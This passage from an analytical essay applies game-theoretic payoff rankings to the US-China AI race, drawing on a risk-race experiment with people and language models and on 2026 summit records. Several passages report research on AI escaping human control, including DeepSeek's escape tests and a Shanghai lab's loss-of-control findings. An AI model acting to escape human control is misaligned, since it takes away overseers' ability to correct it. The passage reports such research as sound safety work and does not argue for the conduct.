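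Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, refitted the main regression to the published data and obtained almost the same coefficients. In a separate analysis of what predicted people's choices, the opponent's previous action accounted for 48% of the predictive weight. They also had language models play the same race. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and 73% to 83% for Google's Gemini models.

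In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafely 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt told it to be tolerant of risk, it chose unsafely 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. Pham and colleagues suggest this happened because unsafe choices put a player in the lead, so the leaders include many players who were already reckless. The same effect could blur the estimates for people.

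Language models are poor substitutes for people in this game. Pham and colleagues tested one model's understanding of it and found that the model recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. Changing the character assigned in the prompt from the most cautious to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, the risk tolerance people showed before the race had almost no connection with how they played.

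### Fear of loss or ordinary catching up?

A player who cared only about money, with no special fear of loss, might also take more risks when behind. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds with a maximum risk of 60%. Each unsafe choice adds 1.4 units to the player's earnings whatever the opponent does. It also adds nearly 7 percentage points to the chance that a winner loses everything, which costs a player with a secure lead about 7 units on average. This risk does not affect a player who is certain to lose the race. It is therefore more profitable to play safe when far ahead and unsafe when far behind. The chance of winning the prize gives a player who is only slightly behind another reason to play unsafe.

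This feature makes the experiment a weak guide to superintelligence, where a catastrophe would also harm a state that took extra risks because it expected to lose.

The experimenters' measure of risk tolerance cannot settle the question either. Before the race, participants chose among six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. Every outcome was a gain, so the task measured how people handle risky gains, not how strongly they dislike losses. Tversky and Kahneman found no general trait of risk aversion or risk seeking in their students, and those who were more cautious about gains tended to take more risk with losses. So someone could choose the safest gamble and still take great risks to avoid falling behind.

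A better test would compare two players who are level in the race and face the same incentives, one of whom has just lost a lead while the other has just caught up. The former leader should take more risks if fear of loss drives unsafe choices, but the two should behave alike if players are only trying to win the prize.

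## Which ranking do Washington and Beijing appear to hold?

The experimenters in the laboratory race set the payoffs and watched what people chose, but outsiders have to infer governments' payoffs from their choices. The most visible choice, racing, is weak evidence because a government that races could be in any of the games except harmony.

How a government responds to news about its rival or about the danger is more telling:

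| If a government | it probably ranks | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| speeds up because its rival does | P above S | Some, for both governments |
| slows down although its rival does not | S above P | None |
| slows down when it sees its rival slow down | R above T | None, because neither has slowed down by choice |
| refuses a mutual pause that it could verify | P above R | None, because the 2026 summits produced no such offer |

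Official statements are weaker evidence, since a government may have reasons to hide its alarm or to exaggerate it.

### What Washington means by winning

Under President Biden, the United States treated AI as a race that a country could lead but not necessarily win, according to Werbach (2025) in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*. It therefore made sense to protect an advantage while also working on dangers that both countries faced. The Trump administration believes that the United States can and should win. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 is subtitled "Winning the Race" and promises that victory will bring "a new golden age of human flourishing". Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety" (quoted in Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*). Trump has said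 that beating China is the main thing that matters (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). These statements suggest that the administration ranks T above R.

But Washington may want market share rather than dominance. Werbach quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, who describes a contest between two "AI stacks" in which the United States wants as much of the world's AI as possible to run on American models and hardware. A country can reach that goal by selling more, and a rival that loses market share keeps its army and its nuclear weapons. Trump now prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so officials who use the phrase don't necessarily mean systems that exceed humans at nearly everything. A government that wants market share has a smaller W and a smaller L than Aschenbrenner imagined, but it will still race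 if it thinks the danger is even smaller.

Chip controls don't show which prize Washington wants. Nor do they show how it ranks the outcomes, because in every one of the games a state does better if its rival holds back. Changes in the controls are slightly more informative. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, on the May 2026 summit, reports that Washington had eased some controls, including those on Nvidia's H200 chip, and kept others strict. A government that expected the race to end in permanent domination would have little reason to let its rival buy better chips.

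On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department again tightened controls on China's access to advanced AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The restrictions cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

The day after the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview, also reported by AsiaOne, that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. A state that ranks P above S would reason this way, answering a dangerous rival by staying ahead of it. Bessent also thought China was probably many years behind in building its own chips. A government that raced only out of fear could treat that gap as room to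 slow down, but Bessent did not. That hints that Washington ranks T above R, though a country can be years behind in chips and much closer in models.

Trump comes closest to deadlock. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he resisted curbs in September while Xi urged safeguards. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. If lost innovation is his real objection, a Chinese pause would not remove it. Others in his administration want both restraint and victory. After the Beijing summit, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Mitchell in *Hegseth* (2026) that he wanted guardrails and also wanted to keep the American advantage, which he called a "competing tension".

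Members of Congress disagree too. Republicans tried to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, as Werbach notes, while Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the ban on superintelligence that ITIF opposed. A member who backed such a ban even if China carried on would be ranking S above P, which is hard to reconcile with the administration's priority of beating China.

### What Beijing fears

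Xi has urged China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, and the government's 2025 AI+ plan calls the technology "a new focus of international competition". Werbach, who quotes both, points out that this language is about getting ahead in a contest, not finishing it.

Chinese officials also write about losing control of AI. In September 2026, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the third edition of its safety guidelines, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, under the direction of the country's internet regulator. The committee observes that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and it calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will outrun people's ability to predict and control it. It also calls innovation the first priority, while asking for equal attention to development and safety. The committee does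 not say which should give way when development and safety conflict, so the framework does not establish a ranking.

When Anthropic researchers said that AI might escape human control, Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Officials have since announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI, Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

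Thorbecke notes that the same government publicly dismisses existential threats as American fearmongering. She doubts that this fully reflects its view, because a party obsessed with control has little reason to allow uncontrolled AI that might weaken its power. Her argument implies a large D. But a party that cares most about staying in power would also dread American domination, which makes L large too. It would then resemble the states in Katzke and Futerman's argument, which end up in a trust dilemma because they care most about survival.

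The gap between what officials say abroad and what they write for their own engineers has two plausible explanations. A government playing chicken would hide its alarm so that its rival could not exploit it. Or Beijing may suspect that the United States is voicing alarm to freeze the race while it is ahead. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) said that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing its lead. They also expected more American curbs to push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. A state that responds to pressure by building faster ranks P above S.

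Suspicion also explains why China responded coolly to Amodei's call for a worldwide slowdown. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework Amid Rising Concerns* (2026) reports that China instead backed a framework led by the United Nations and said that no single nation or company could solve the problem. Both responses concern who sets the terms, so they don't show that Beijing would refuse a pause on terms it had helped to write.

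### What the leaders put in writing

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that their officials had met by 24 September, while Trump was still rejecting guardrails in public. The Biden administration had already held such a meeting in Geneva in May 2024.

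After Xi's state visit to Washington in September, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), whose seventh item sets up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House published a matching account but added that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", a term missing from the Chinese list. Berkowitz notes that neither side has made clear which incidents would justify using the channel.

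The Shenzhen talks in November left less on paper. Xinhua's account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), gives AI one sentence. Other claims rest on what Americans said afterwards:

| Point | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| A regular dialogue on AI | Both governments' written accounts, September |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments' written accounts, September |
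| AI must always stay under human control | China's written account, November, as a remark by Xi |
| The two countries need "joint guardrails" | Trump's comments to reporters, November |
| Humans must take part in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's television interview, November |

Xinhua's account does not mention the military understanding. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. It extends a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi that only a human may decide to use nuclear weapons.

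None of the points in the table limits how fast either country develops AI. Two states in deadlock could accept all of them, because neither a hotline nor a human in the chain of command would make either side fall behind in the race. The September summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Before the summit, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country was ready to slow down but that they had plenty to discuss. *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) called a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the worst risks.

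### A race to dominate or a shared alarm

Some Chinese scholars describe the race much as Aschenbrenner does. In *A 'New Yalta' for AI Governance?*, Sheng (2025), a researcher at the University of Hong Kong, writes that both sides believe control of AI will reshape the world order and that missing the moment means losing dominance. Sheng calls the result a prisoner's dilemma. Washington has moved from restraining AI to accelerating it, Beijing has long put development ahead of governance, and distrust keeps them from cooperating even if they see that both would gain.

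Sheng recommends a standing dialogue, openness in negotiations and small steps that build understanding. Those measures could be enough in a trust dilemma, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

Siddiqui and colleagues offer the best evidence for shared alarm. They compared 44 American and Chinese documents, from government policies to companies' reports on their own models, and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. This overlap is harder to dismiss as diplomacy because they left out international declarations and compared what each side tells its own people. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and Trump has since revoked Biden's executive order on AI, one of their main American sources.

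The overlap is also strongest on ordinary problems, such as users not knowing how a system works. Two governments can list the same dangers and still disagree about whether a catastrophe would be worse than domination by the other.

Safety work by companies is similarly ambiguous. Thorbecke reports that Tencent published an 81-page safety document with outside evaluations for its latest model, and that DeepSeek hired outsiders to test whether one of its models could escape human control. Such reports had been rare. In an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, only 3.6% had a published safety report. These precautions suggest that Chinese developers take the danger seriously, but a company can test its models carefully while building them as fast as it can.

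### Is Beijing racing for superintelligence at all?

Werbach thinks artificial general intelligence matters less to leading Chinese developers than to American ones, and that China sees AI as a means rather than an end. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China concentrates on spreading AI through its economy.

China's conduct gives this view some support. Chinese companies have released many of their best models for anyone to download, and Werbach assumes that the state encouraged them. A government that expected the winner of the race to dominate permanently would be unlikely to let its companies share their work with its rival. Bessent says that China has ordered few H200 chips because it is trying to build its own. If he is right, Beijing is giving up speed now for independence later, which makes sense only in a long contest.

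Werbach wrote in November 2025, however, and the evidence has changed since. TC260 now treats self-improving AI as a present trend. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, has said that making such systems safe will require international cooperation. Thorbecke notes that Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest model closed.

How to interpret American behaviour depends on whether China is choosing not to race. If it is, the United States is choosing between racing alone and mutual restraint, and continuing at full speed would suggest that Washington ranks T above R, unless it has misjudged China. But if China is slow only because it lacks chips, its pace does not reveal its ranking. Washington could not count on that pace to last, so a government in a trust dilemma would have good reason to keep racing.

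### Pressure at home

Warnings also come from inside both countries. Thorbecke reports that a Shanghai safety lab with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic ingredients of a loss of human control were already present and measurable. She welcomes such work because it weakens the American argument that China prevents the United States from slowing down. That argument would weaken further if Beijing acted on the findings by slowing its own developers.

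In the United States, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI are reportedly concerned that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. This suggests that they prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. It doesn't show whether they would want their country to slow down while the other raced on, so it fits chicken, the trust dilemma and the prisoner's dilemma.

### Companies that hold back alone

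Neither government has held back alone, but some companies have given something up. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Thorbecke reports, and Zhipu reviewed the security of its GLM 5.3 model before releasing it in stages. These steps limit misuse of a model but not how fast the developer builds the next one, so a firm that ranked P above S could take them without hurting its chances in the race much.

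A company that slowed its research would provide a better test, but even that could be misleading. Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. A company that followed this rule would speed up again before a rival overtook it, so it would never have to accept S.

A company that went further might make the world only a little safer, since in Gan's model its rivals would slow down only partly. In the five-number model, this means that one more racer adds little risk, which favours P over S. A worried firm would then have little reason to drop out just to make the race safer.

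S could be either better or worse for states than for companies. A government could slow down every developer in its territory at once, which would reduce the danger far more than one developer stopping while the others carry on. But a state that falls behind might lose its independence, whereas a firm loses customers.
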